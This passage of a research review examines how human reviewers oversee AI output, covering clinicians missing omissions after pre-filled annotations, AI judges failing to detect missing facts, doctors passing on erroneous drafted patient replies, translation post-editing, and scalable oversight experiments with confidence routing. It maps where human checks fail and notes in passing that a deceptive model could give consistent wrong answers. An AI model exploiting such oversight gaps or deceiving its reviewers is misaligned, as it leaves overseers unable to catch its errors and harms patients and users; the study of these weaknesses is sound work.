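Clinicians did worse when the software failed on a term it could normally handle. When the researchers had removed the right label from the list, clinicians searched 73% of the time and recorded the right concept for 53% of the terms, compared with 76% for the other two groups on the same terms. Some clinicians with the weakened list chose a related label, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo" when the right one was "echocardiogram", and others recorded that no label existed.

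Skipped searches could explain nearly all of that loss. If the clinicians had done as well as the group without recommendations whenever they searched, and failed whenever they didn't, they would have got about 55% (0.73 × 76%). This rough calculation suggests that the clinicians could find the right label when they searched. They searched less often because they expected the software to have found it already.

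### What clinicians stopped adding

In the second stage, the software marked and labelled terms before the clinicians began. The clinicians could accept, change or delete these annotations and add their own. The pre-filled annotations covered 76% of the terms that belonged in the record. The researchers reassigned the clinicians to four groups, one of which worked without pre-filled annotations. This control group had only three people, and the others had four, five and five. The four groups total 17 people rather than 18, and the paper does not explain the difference.

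Clinicians kept more than 99% of the pre-filled annotations that were entirely right. The median clinician accepted unchanged 17% of those that marked a real term but gave it the wrong label. Ten people accepted the label "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. One group also saw marks on text that should not have been marked, such as the word "sister", and kept about a third of them. Flags showing the software's confidence made no noticeable difference.

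Clinicians were much worse at adding what the software had left out. The median clinician with pre-filled annotations marked 58% of the remaining terms, compared with 74% in the control group. Levy and colleagues also compared each person's recall of these terms with their own first-stage recall of similar terms. With pre-filled annotations, it fell by 12% on average. In the control group, it rose by 4%, so the second set of notes was probably not harder.

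Comparing each person's work with their own earlier work makes the result more convincing than a control group of three could alone. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant, but a larger study could well find a smaller or bigger drop.

The gap was widest for compound terms. Clinicians marked 31% of them with pre-filled annotations and 64% without. Everyone in the control group marked "decompensated CHF", a worsening of congestive heart failure, but only half of those given pre-filled annotations did. The software pre-filled exact matches with the vocabulary, so it may have marked "CHF" alone. A reviewer who sees part of a phrase marked may assume the whole phrase has been annotated.

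The clinicians did not notice the change in themselves. In the exit survey, all of them said that the pre-filled annotations had made the other terms easier to mark. One wrote, "I made sure to double check", but their recall of those terms had fallen from 63% to 37%. How much a clinician's recall fell was unrelated to how well they had done in the first stage.

Pre-filling still raised recall slightly overall, because people working alone also overlook easy terms. The median clinician in the control group missed about 11% of the terms that the software had annotated correctly for the others. Let *m* be the share of terms that the software marks, *g* the gain in recall on those terms and *l* the loss on the rest. The change in total recall is then

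*mg* − (1 − *m*)*l*.

When *m* = 0.76, total recall rises by almost 4 points if the gain (*g*) is about 10 percentage points and the loss (*l*) is 16. The gain and loss balance when *m* = *l*/(*g* + *l*), or about 62%. With the same gain and loss, software that marked only half of the terms would lower total recall by 3 points. Levy and colleagues report that existing systems extracted only about half of the concepts in a note fully correctly. A more complete tool would leave fewer terms to find, but reviewers might search less carefully for them, so *l* could rise with *m*.

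The total also counts every term equally, although only the terms the software missed add information it lacked. The clinicians recorded fewer of those terms when they had help.

### Topics missing from a list

Reviewers can also leave out whole categories. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts listed the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked without suggestions, and two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and text already labelled with those topics. The first two found 14 and 21 topics and combined them into a list of 27. The two with suggestions found 14 and 12, and agreed on a list of 12. They mostly grouped or removed the model's topics instead of adding new ones.

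A longer list is not necessarily better, since it may split one topic into several. Each expert read an assigned transcript, and there were only two experts on each side, so the transcripts or the experts themselves may explain some of the difference. The final list is more telling. All four experts discussed both lists and agreed on 20 topics, and five of them, including policing and surveillance, civil society advocacy and academia, did not appear in any form on the model's list.

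Some of the topics the model missed were substantial. The experts had labeled 16% of the text in the first set of interviews as civil society advocacy. Policing and surveillance accounted for about 6%, and the experts insisted on keeping it. These topics reached the final list because two people had read their transcripts without the model's suggestions. If all four had started from the model's list, they might have omitted these topics and had no other list to compare against.

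The omission would also have carried over into later work. In a second stage, the experts used the 20 agreed topics to label new interviews, so a topic missing from the list could not have appeared in the labels, however carefully the experts read. Choi and colleagues found that the experts worked more than twice as fast with the model's suggestions than without them, and agreed with the model much more often.

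### Asking another model what is missing

An operator might use a second AI model to look for omissions, but models have trouble with this too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on notes of medical consultations. Each judge read the transcript and scored two versions of the note, one intact and one with a planted error. When the researchers had added or altered a fact, the judges gave the flawed note a lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's design. When the researchers had removed a fact, the rate was 50% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

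Rewording the instructions, improving them automatically and taking repeated votes did not make the judges usable for finding omissions. It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript first and then check whether each one appeared in the note, which turns an open search into a series of specific questions. Even then, one version flagged only 25% of notes with a missing fact, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%, and another flagged 37%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. Both versions failed when the note still mentioned the removed fact under another heading.

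Doctors may be better than AI judges at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment with planted errors in which doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. This is compatible with the result from Levy's clinicians, because the 2025 experiment compared two kinds of error, while Levy and colleagues compared people with and without pre-filled work. Doctors could be equally good at finding both kinds of error and still find fewer omissions when software has pre-filled part of the work.

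## What happens when people edit machine-written text

People who start from a pre-filled list of labels add fewer of the labels it omits than people who start from scratch. Gaps may be even harder to notice in prose, because a well-written paragraph looks finished.

Suppose a model drafts a safer reply to replace the chatbot's dangerous answer about painkillers. A reviewer writing that reply from scratch would have to decide what the user needs to know, what to put first, how to word it and when to stop. A reviewer who edits the draft starts with its content, order, wording and length already set, and each stays as it is unless the reviewer changes it.

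People also attend to different things when they edit than when they write from scratch. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye surgeons answer patients' questions about cataract surgery with and without drafts. When writing from scratch, one surgeon kept wondering, "Am I forgetting something?" When editing, another complained of "a maze of information" and found it hard to decide what to add and what to delete.

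Fluent prose gives an editor few cues that a fact is wrong. The label "legal advice" looks odd beside a sentence about dosage, but a sentence with the wrong number of hours reads as smoothly as one with the right number. Only an editor who knows the right number or looks it up will notice the error, and if a warning is missing, the editor has no sentence to check.

### What edit distance measures

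Translators have long worked this way. They call it post-editing, which means that a person corrects and revises a translation made by a machine. Researchers often measure how much the person changed by edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turn the draft into the final text. A common version in translation research is the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER. It counts words inserted, deleted or replaced and phrases moved, and divides the total by the length of the edited text:

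HTER = number of edits / number of words in the edited text.

Suppose the safer reply reads: "Do not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Wait at least four hours between doses." Both sentences are right for this medicine. Another version of the draft changes only "four hours" to "two hours", which is dangerous.

| Interval in the draft | What the editor does | HTER | Final reply |
|---|---|---|---|
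| Four hours | Adds "Please" at the start | 1/18, or 5.6% | Right |
| Two hours | Adds "Please" at the start | 1/18, or 5.6% | Dangerous |
| Two hours | Changes "two" to "four" | 1/17, or 5.9% | Right |

An operator who sees an average HTER of about 6% cannot tell whether the drafts were good, the editors were careful, or neither. To find out, someone who knows the right answers has to compare drafts with final texts, error by error.

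Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared how two groups edited machine-translated abstracts. Three systems had translated the abstracts, which came from papers on language technology, from English into French. One group was 16 researchers in that field, who mostly edited abstracts of their own papers. The other was four people from the translation world, a mix of translators, linguists, teachers and students. The researchers made more than 18 edits per 100 words, and the second group made about 8.

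Minder and colleagues offer two explanations for the translators' low figure. Translators learn to make only necessary changes, or these translators may have lacked the specialist knowledge to see what was wrong. The 24 abstracts that both groups edited suggest that lack of knowledge played a part:

| What happened to the machine's text | Researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 255 | 194 |
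| Error changed, but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Error left untouched | 68 | 131 |
| Correct text replaced with other correct text | 99 | 49 |
| Correct text made wrong | 33 | 26 |

The translators left 37% of the machine's errors untouched, and the researchers left 19%. The researchers also rewrote much text that was already correct, so part of their higher edit distance reflected preference. The size of the gap may differ in other groups, because there were only four translators and the researchers knew what their own papers were supposed to say.

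### Speed and quality in translation

Much of the research on whether machine drafts help translators dates from before 2025 and concerns older systems. In 2013, Green, Heer and Manning compared edited machine drafts with unaided translations of Wikipedia articles from English into Arabic, French and German. According to *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019), crowdworkers who ranked the sentences preferred the edited versions in all three languages. *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) lists the 2013 study among several early ones that found drafts made translators more productive.

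In *DivEMT*, 18 professionals translated the same English documents into six languages, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a draft from one of two machine translation systems. Editing was consistently faster, but how much faster varied widely by language and system. Even without drafts, translating into Italian or Ukrainian took about twice as long per word as translating into Turkish. Each language had only three translators, so it is hard to separate the effects of language and translator. *DivEMT* did not assess the quality of the final translations, so some of the time saved could have come from missed errors.

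Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human-Only*, did measure quality. They compared 11 ways of producing a translation at Google, with people or machines writing the first version and people, machines or nobody editing it. Expert raters marked the errors, which gave each method an average error score per passage. Lower scores are better:

| First version | Editor | English to German | Chinese to English |
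|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translator | None | 3.79 | 2.05 |
| Professional translator | Person | 3.53 | 1.91 |
| Professional translator | Language model | 2.76 | 1.82 |
| Best machine system | None | 3.30 | 2.22 |
| Best machine system | Person | 2.98 | 1.87 |
| Best machine system | Language model | 3.36 | 1.94 |

In both language pairs, people who edited the best machine translation did significantly better than professionals who translated from scratch. Liu and colleagues assumed, based on industry practice, that editing costs about 60% as much as ordinary translation. The quality of human translation also varied widely. An older set of human translations of the same texts scored 2.80 in German, better than the edited machine version, but 5.63 in English, worse than every other method.

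Editing improved the text most when a person edited a machine's writing or a machine edited a person's. Human editors changed 68% of the machine's German passages but only 35% of those written by a person, although the person's version had the worse error score. Liu and colleagues suggest that people notice errors more readily in machine text because its patterns are less familiar than those in human translations. If so, editors may overlook more errors in machine text as it becomes more like their own writing.

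Changing more text does not mean catching more errors. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human editors altered about 52% of the passages in human first drafts, while language models rewrote 87% to 99% of them.

Editing also removes some kinds of error better than others. When people edited the best system's German translations, the share of passages without any error rose from 33.5% to 45.7%, but major errors, about half of which concerned accuracy, fell by only 4.3%, or roughly nine out of 211. When they edited a weaker system's translations, major errors fell by 41%. A plausible explanation is that editors readily fix blatant mistakes and awkward phrasing, but most of the serious mistakes left in a good draft are hard for a reader to see.

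### Traces of the draft in the final text

Edited text can be free of errors and still resemble machine output. Toral compared edited machine translations with unaided human translations in three existing collections, using measures such as the type-token ratio. This is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, so it is lower when the writer repeats words more. Compared with unaided translations, the ratio was 1% to 5% lower in edited translations and 3% to 11% lower in raw machine output. Editors had therefore restored some but not all of the variety that the machine output lacked. Edited translations also tended to stay closer to the source language.

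Two of these comparisons are less reliable than the third. In one collection the unaided translators were not necessarily professionals, and in another they worked from a different source language than the machine did. But the difference in vocabulary also appeared in the third collection, news translated from Chinese into English, where professionals did both the unaided translation and the editing.

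Such traces may matter to readers. Toral cites a 2009 study of a software manual in which participants rated edited translations higher for accuracy and unaided ones higher for style. They preferred the unaided version 63% of the time. Leaving the machine's wording in place was not a mistake, so counting errors would not have revealed the difference.

### Marking the places that may be wrong

Software could add cues if fluent text gives editors too few. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with professional translators who edited machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Twelve edited translations into Italian and twelve into Dutch. In each language, three saw plain text and nine saw highlights on words that might be wrong. The highlights were based on a model trained to find errors, the translation system's own uncertainty, or the places that at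 least two of three earlier editors had changed.

The researchers had also planted 13 critical errors, for example by adding a negation or swapping numbers. Translators with highlights edited 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators without. The gain was modest, but such errors are the hardest to notice in a fluent sentence. Most translators nevertheless said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some called the highlights distracting.

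Highlights increased editing in Italian and reduced it in Dutch. Italian translators changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. Dutch translators changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them, and concentrated their edits on the highlighted words. Sarti and colleagues suspect a cultural difference, but with three people per condition, individual habits could explain much of the difference. The Dutch pattern is more worrying for oversight, because an editor who relies on highlights may read the rest of the text less closely.

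### When doctors edit replies to patients

In many health systems, a language model drafts doctors' replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond*, examined how much of such a draft remains after a doctor edits it. Six cancer doctors in Boston answered invented patient messages, first unaided and then by editing replies from GPT-4, a 2023 model. Each doctor handled 26 messages in both stages.

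The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies covered much the same topics as the drafts and differed clearly in content from the doctors' own replies. Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts less often included the doctor's next steps or instructions to come in for an examination. They more often included explanations of the condition, self-care advice and instructions for what to do if things got worse.

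Chen and colleagues concluded that doctors may adopt the model's assessment of the case instead of using the model to phrase their own. Some of the extra material may help patients, since a busy doctor who writes 34 words probably leaves out useful information. But in 7% of their assessments, the doctors thought the draft risked severe harm if left unedited, usually because it misjudged how urgent the problem was. That is a serious weakness because the drafts seldom tell patients to come in. The study had no independent standard for the right reply, so it shows that drafts changed what doctors wrote, but not whether it improved.

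Eye surgeons in Sharma's study did better when they started from a model's draft. They answered 144 common questions in three ways: from scratch, by editing a draft, or by telling the model how to revise its draft. Other surgeons then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

| | From scratch | Edited directly | Edited by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
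| Average length | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Answers rated harmful, of 144 | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Both kinds of edited answer also got higher ratings for accuracy and completeness. This is good evidence that editing can beat writing from scratch on routine questions, at least when the answers written from scratch are very short.

The surgeons saved time mainly by leaving drafts alone. They changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly, and the edited answers took 50 seconds on average, about as long as writing a new one. Their edits included 39 deletions and 27 replacements but only 14 additions. Some corrections were important. For example, a surgeon reversed a draft's assurance to patients that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery.

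Editors did not correct everything they disagreed with. One surgeon usually tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their heads, but he left "one week" in a draft because it was "not completely wrong". A colleague rating that answer might well accept one week too, so ratings can be high even when the answer doesn't reflect the surgeon's own judgment.

### Errors that doctors sent on

In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested whether doctors catch errors in drafts. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis,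 a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each of the four faulty drafts, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least four others per draft edited the text but left the error in, so an edit doesn't prove that somebody checked the facts. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts, and 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy.

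All the doctors had drafts to work from, so the simulation does not measure how many of these errors the drafts caused. A doctor working alone would be unlikely to have made the same spelling mistake, but might also have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug or been unaware of the latest vaccine guidance. The result still shows that, under these conditions, a doctor's approval was weak evidence that a draft was safe.

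Human review can work much better. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors are mostly swapped, dropped or added words. A wrong word often makes a sentence look odd, which probably helps reviewers notice it.

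Newer systems have a language model summarise the consultation. The notes read fluently, but O'Kane and colleagues report that 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content, and that relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences was missing from the notes. About 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. Omissions were more common, and the reviewers judged that they may be particularly hard to spot.

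### Choosing a draft and checking it

These experiments showed every participant a draft, but in daily work clinicians can ignore drafts and often do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in a large New York health system for almost a year and found a use rate of 19.4%. The rate rose from 12% to 20% after the health system improved its instructions to the model. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found similar rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20% in three other live trials.

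Low use of drafts doesn't necessarily mean that people checked them carefully. The New York system wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so a draft could go unused without anyone having read and rejected it. Doctors also preferred short drafts, and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so a person can reject a draft for its style without checking its facts.

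Clinicians also disagree about which drafts are worth using. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (2024), 16 primary care doctors judged whether replies written by people or by a model would make usable drafts. Their agreement was 0.012 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Choosing and checking affect patients in different ways. Let *u* be the share of drafts that clinicians use, *e* the share of those used drafts that contain a serious error, and *c* the share of those errors that clinicians correct. The share of all drafts that end up as a reply with a serious error is then

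*u* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose a clinic uses 20% of its drafts, 5% of those contain a serious error, and clinicians correct a third of the faulty ones. About 7 of every 1,000 drafts then lead to a harmful reply. If the clinic uses 60% of its drafts and nothing else changes, the figure is 20. But a patient who gets a reply based on a draft faces the same risk in both cases, about 1 in 30. Using fewer drafts lowers that risk only if clinicians reject faulty drafts more often than sound ones. If they choose by length or tone, the drafts they use may be as likely to contain errors as the ones they ignore.

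Once clinicians have chosen a draft, they may keep most of it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), a study at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, clinicians used the draft as a template for 58% of messages. Those who kept more than a tenth of the draft kept about 86% of it on average. They may have picked drafts they already agreed with, or they may have stopped looking for problems once they decided the draft would do. The drafts contained no planted errors, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. A draft can also influence clinicians who read it and then write a reply from scratch, unless they settled on an answer first.

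### How much editing a draft should need

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tried to estimate how much work drafts would save if clinicians insisted on their own version. They had another model compare drafts, sentence by sentence, with replies that clinicians had written themselves. It counted what a clinician would have to add to the draft and delete from it. The best systems reduced this work by only 25% to 26%.

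Much of the remaining work evidently came from differences between competent clinicians rather than from model errors. One clinician's reply, used as the draft for another clinician answering the same message, saved just 24%. A clinician can therefore edit a draft heavily because of personal judgment, or lightly because of inattention.

Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special adaptation did so in 2%. The models assessed the patient's condition in 89% of replies, and clinicians did so in 34%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives an example from the same project. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. The doctor replaced that with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Every sentence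 in such a draft can be reasonable, so the editor also has to notice when the most important question is missing.

Researchers at Dartmouth warn that doctors may spend longer editing machine-written drafts than writing their own. They have not yet measured this, because no clinician edited the drafts in their study. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once doctors need to change less than 30% of the text.

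Studies of live use have mostly found no overall time savings. At the hospital where clinicians used 58% of drafts, they wrote faster with a draft but took longer to get started. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024), doctors with drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long to reply and wrote longer replies. In New York, however, patients got replies about 7% sooner. Clinicians may still find the work easier with drafts. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (2024) found no change in reading or writing time, but users reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion.

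Seegmiller estimated how much clinicians would need to edit the drafts to turn them into the replies they would have written themselves. The cancer doctors in Boston edited much less than that, since their final replies stayed close to the drafts. A hospital that sees only small edits might conclude that its drafts match its doctors' judgment, when the doctors would have written something else on their own.

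Newer models will probably increase the share of drafts that clinicians use. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of expected editing effort, drafts from Epic, a supplier of health record software, averaged 2.38. Drafts from two systems managed by the researchers' institution, based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.46 and 1.41. The study measured neither editing time nor safety. If drafts improve enough that clinicians use most of them, fewer should contain errors, but clinicians will also have less practice at finding the errors that remain.

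## What human judges add in scalable oversight experiments

As a model's drafts improve, the errors that remain become harder for a reviewer to find. Research on scalable oversight deals with the extreme case, in which the model is usually right and the person checking it knows less than it does. In that case, a person assisted by the model can do much better than an unaided person but still worse than the model alone, so an experiment has to compare assisted people with both.

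### Putting a model between novices and experts

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test oversight methods before models outperform everyone. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then judge how well they did. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

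Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple scalable oversight experiment at Anthropic, using answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions by chatting with an unreliable assistant. One group got exam questions on school, university and professional subjects from the MMLU benchmark. The other group answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. On both tasks, assisted participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

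Bowman and colleagues' experiment had only ten participants, five per task. They left out one person from each group who had done better without help than the model had. This was reasonable, because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but it left four per task.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the assistant fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and a replication showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the assistant's. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions may lead to longer conversations. On the story questions, the number of messages was unrelated to whether people answered correctly.

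Such a strategy could still produce a gain of that size. Suppose people know the answer to a share *k* of the questions, know that they know it, and accept the model's answer to the rest. If the model is right a share *a* of the time on both kinds of question, the pair's accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*)*a*,

which is *k*(1 − *a*) higher than the model's. With invented values of 30% for *k* and 65% for *a*, the gain is 10.5 points, although nobody has checked anything the model wrote. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the same people add only 1.5 points.

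### Questions that people cannot answer alone

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions on subjects that most people know very little about. In their first study, 192 crowdworkers each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first guessed between two possible answers, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for three of the four questions each person saw, and participants knew that it was right most of the time. The instructions also included tips from Bowman's experiment, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether the model contradicted itself.

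Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. People would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time.

Each of the 192 people had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them got that question right. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model had supported the right answer after all. In 40 others, people had noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions works only if the model is inconsistent when it is wrong. A more capable model, or one trying to deceive, may give the same wrong answer every time.

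Half of the participants also read two model-written arguments, one for each answer, before they questioned the model. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They were clearly more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, but these were only a quarter of the total. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Sekwenz and colleagues similarly found that arguments on both sides helped people reporting illegal posts mainly when the AI's single proposal was wrong.

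### Twenty minutes of research

People in the first study had no outside sources and spent about seven minutes per question. For a second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on the same four subjects over several weeks. Participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The model was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also got a list of points to look up, written by the same model.

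People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. The list may have been too weak to help, since experts thought only about 40% of its points would steer a non-expert in a useful direction.

After researching the question, people were more confident in the model's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Someone who finds a web page supporting one of the model's minor claims may feel reassured about its conclusion too. But a difficult legal question can also mislead a person who never saw the model's answer. To isolate confirmation bias, researchers would have to measure how confident people become in the same wrong answers when they research the question without the model.

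Ten other people did the research without AI answers and were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more than those of the assisted groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 assisted participants, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. Still, the scores are what one would expect if the model's answers moved everyone's accuracy towards its own 75%, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. Comparing only average accuracy would show no difference between the groups.

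### Letting the model's confidence decide

Bowman's participants decided for themselves when to rely on the model. Confidence-based routing automates that decision, and people see only cases where the model's confidence is at or below a set threshold.

Let *q* be the share of items that go to people, *h* the people's accuracy on those items and *a* the model's accuracy on the same items. Routing changes overall accuracy by

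*q*(*h* − *a*).

Human judges improve on the model's results only if its confidence is lower when it is wrong, so that its mistakes collect in the queue for human review. The judges also have to make different mistakes from the model, or they will do just as badly on the items where the model does poorly.

Both conditions held in the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues. People rated 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them than the AI, which accounts for a gain of 1.6 points. Showing people the AI's evidence raised accuracy further:

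| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Individual people, unaided | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of unaided people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people rating its doubtful cases | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence rating its doubtful cases | 91.3% |

Human raters never saw the AI's confident mistakes. The published percentages imply that the AI rated about 236 sentences wrongly. About 111 of these were among the 280 doubtful cases, and the other 125 or so were above the confidence threshold. The AI wrongly rated only about one in 13 sentences above the threshold, but these made up more than half of its mistakes. Even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%.

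A higher threshold would have sent more of these mistakes to people, along with many correct ratings that people might have changed to wrong ones. Routing to unaided people beat the AI alone only at thresholds below about 0.74. Jain and colleagues also chose their threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they report results on, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

### Ten ways to help a rater

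Jain and colleagues then tested what to show people who rate the doubtful cases. They divided crowdworkers into ten groups, with about 72 people in each. One group worked alone. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output, which had five components:

- search results from the web
- evidence, meaning quotes that the AI had selected from those results
- reasoning about each claim in the sentence
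- judgments on whether the claims and the whole sentence were accurate
- the AI's confidence.

In a setup resembling a single-round debate, the tenth group saw two full outputs without the confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. The 45% figure is an estimate calculated from the other two figures in its row.

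| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Search results with evidence were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did not measurably lower accuracy when it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and judgments, they did even better on sentences the AI had rated correctly, but much worse than unaided raters on those it had rated incorrectly. This comparison with unaided raters is direct evidence of over-reliance. Showing an overall judgment with the AI's confidence score also caused over-reliance, but showing the judgment alone did not clearly do so.

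Evidence can be useful even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may have found the right web page but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the quote has to draw their own conclusion. However, all nine kinds of help made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them most.

The best form of help depends on how often the AI is right. Adding its reasoning and judgments to the evidence helped by about 7 points when the AI was right and hurt by about 19 when it was wrong. At those rates, the additions help overall only if the AI is right at least about three-quarters of the time. On the doubtful sentences it was right 60.5% of the time. An operator who tests an assistant on all cases but shows it to people only on doubtful ones may therefore choose the wrong design.

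Raters who saw two opposing outputs did not over-rely on the AI, but the outputs didn't help them when the AI was right either. Their accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups, although the difference from the unaided group could be due to chance. They had to read twice as much text as in the next longest version, and some may have ignored it. The AI also had no training in arguing both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

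In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters did somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but the bonus did not reduce over-reliance among people who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments.

### What practice does to the benefit

The 91.3% in the table of overall results came from a later round that was open to everyone who had taken part before, whereas the 89.3% came from the first round. Part of the difference may therefore be due to practice. A third round compared experienced raters with and without help at the same time. Using their majority votes on the doubtful cases gave these overall results:

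| What experienced raters saw | Overall accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgments | 89.3% |
| All of these and the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

The benefit of evidence had almost disappeared. On the doubtful sentences, showing raters the full output with confidence lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Evidence probably helped the less experienced raters, since the ten groups had worked during the same period and differed mainly in what they saw. But individual raters' unaided accuracy on the whole set also rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the third, so an operator with a stable team may gain more from practice than from an assistant.

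These effects may differ in size with current systems. The sentences came from late 2023 and early 2024 versions of Google's chatbot, and the fact-checker was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, also an old model. A better fact-checker would leave fewer mistakes for people to correct, and crowdworkers might be less able to correct those that remained.

### When confidence carries no information

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried routing on a much wider range of tasks. They collected questions from exams, long stories, logic puzzles and web research, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. More than 400 crowdworkers also answered, at least three per question.

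On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best routing method reached 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone of 0.4 points, or about four questions. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. If the software had sent people exactly those questions, overall accuracy would have been 77.8%. People evidently knew things that the AI did not, but the routing achieved only about a twentieth of the possible gain. These figures may understate what people could add independently, because participants were allowed to consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

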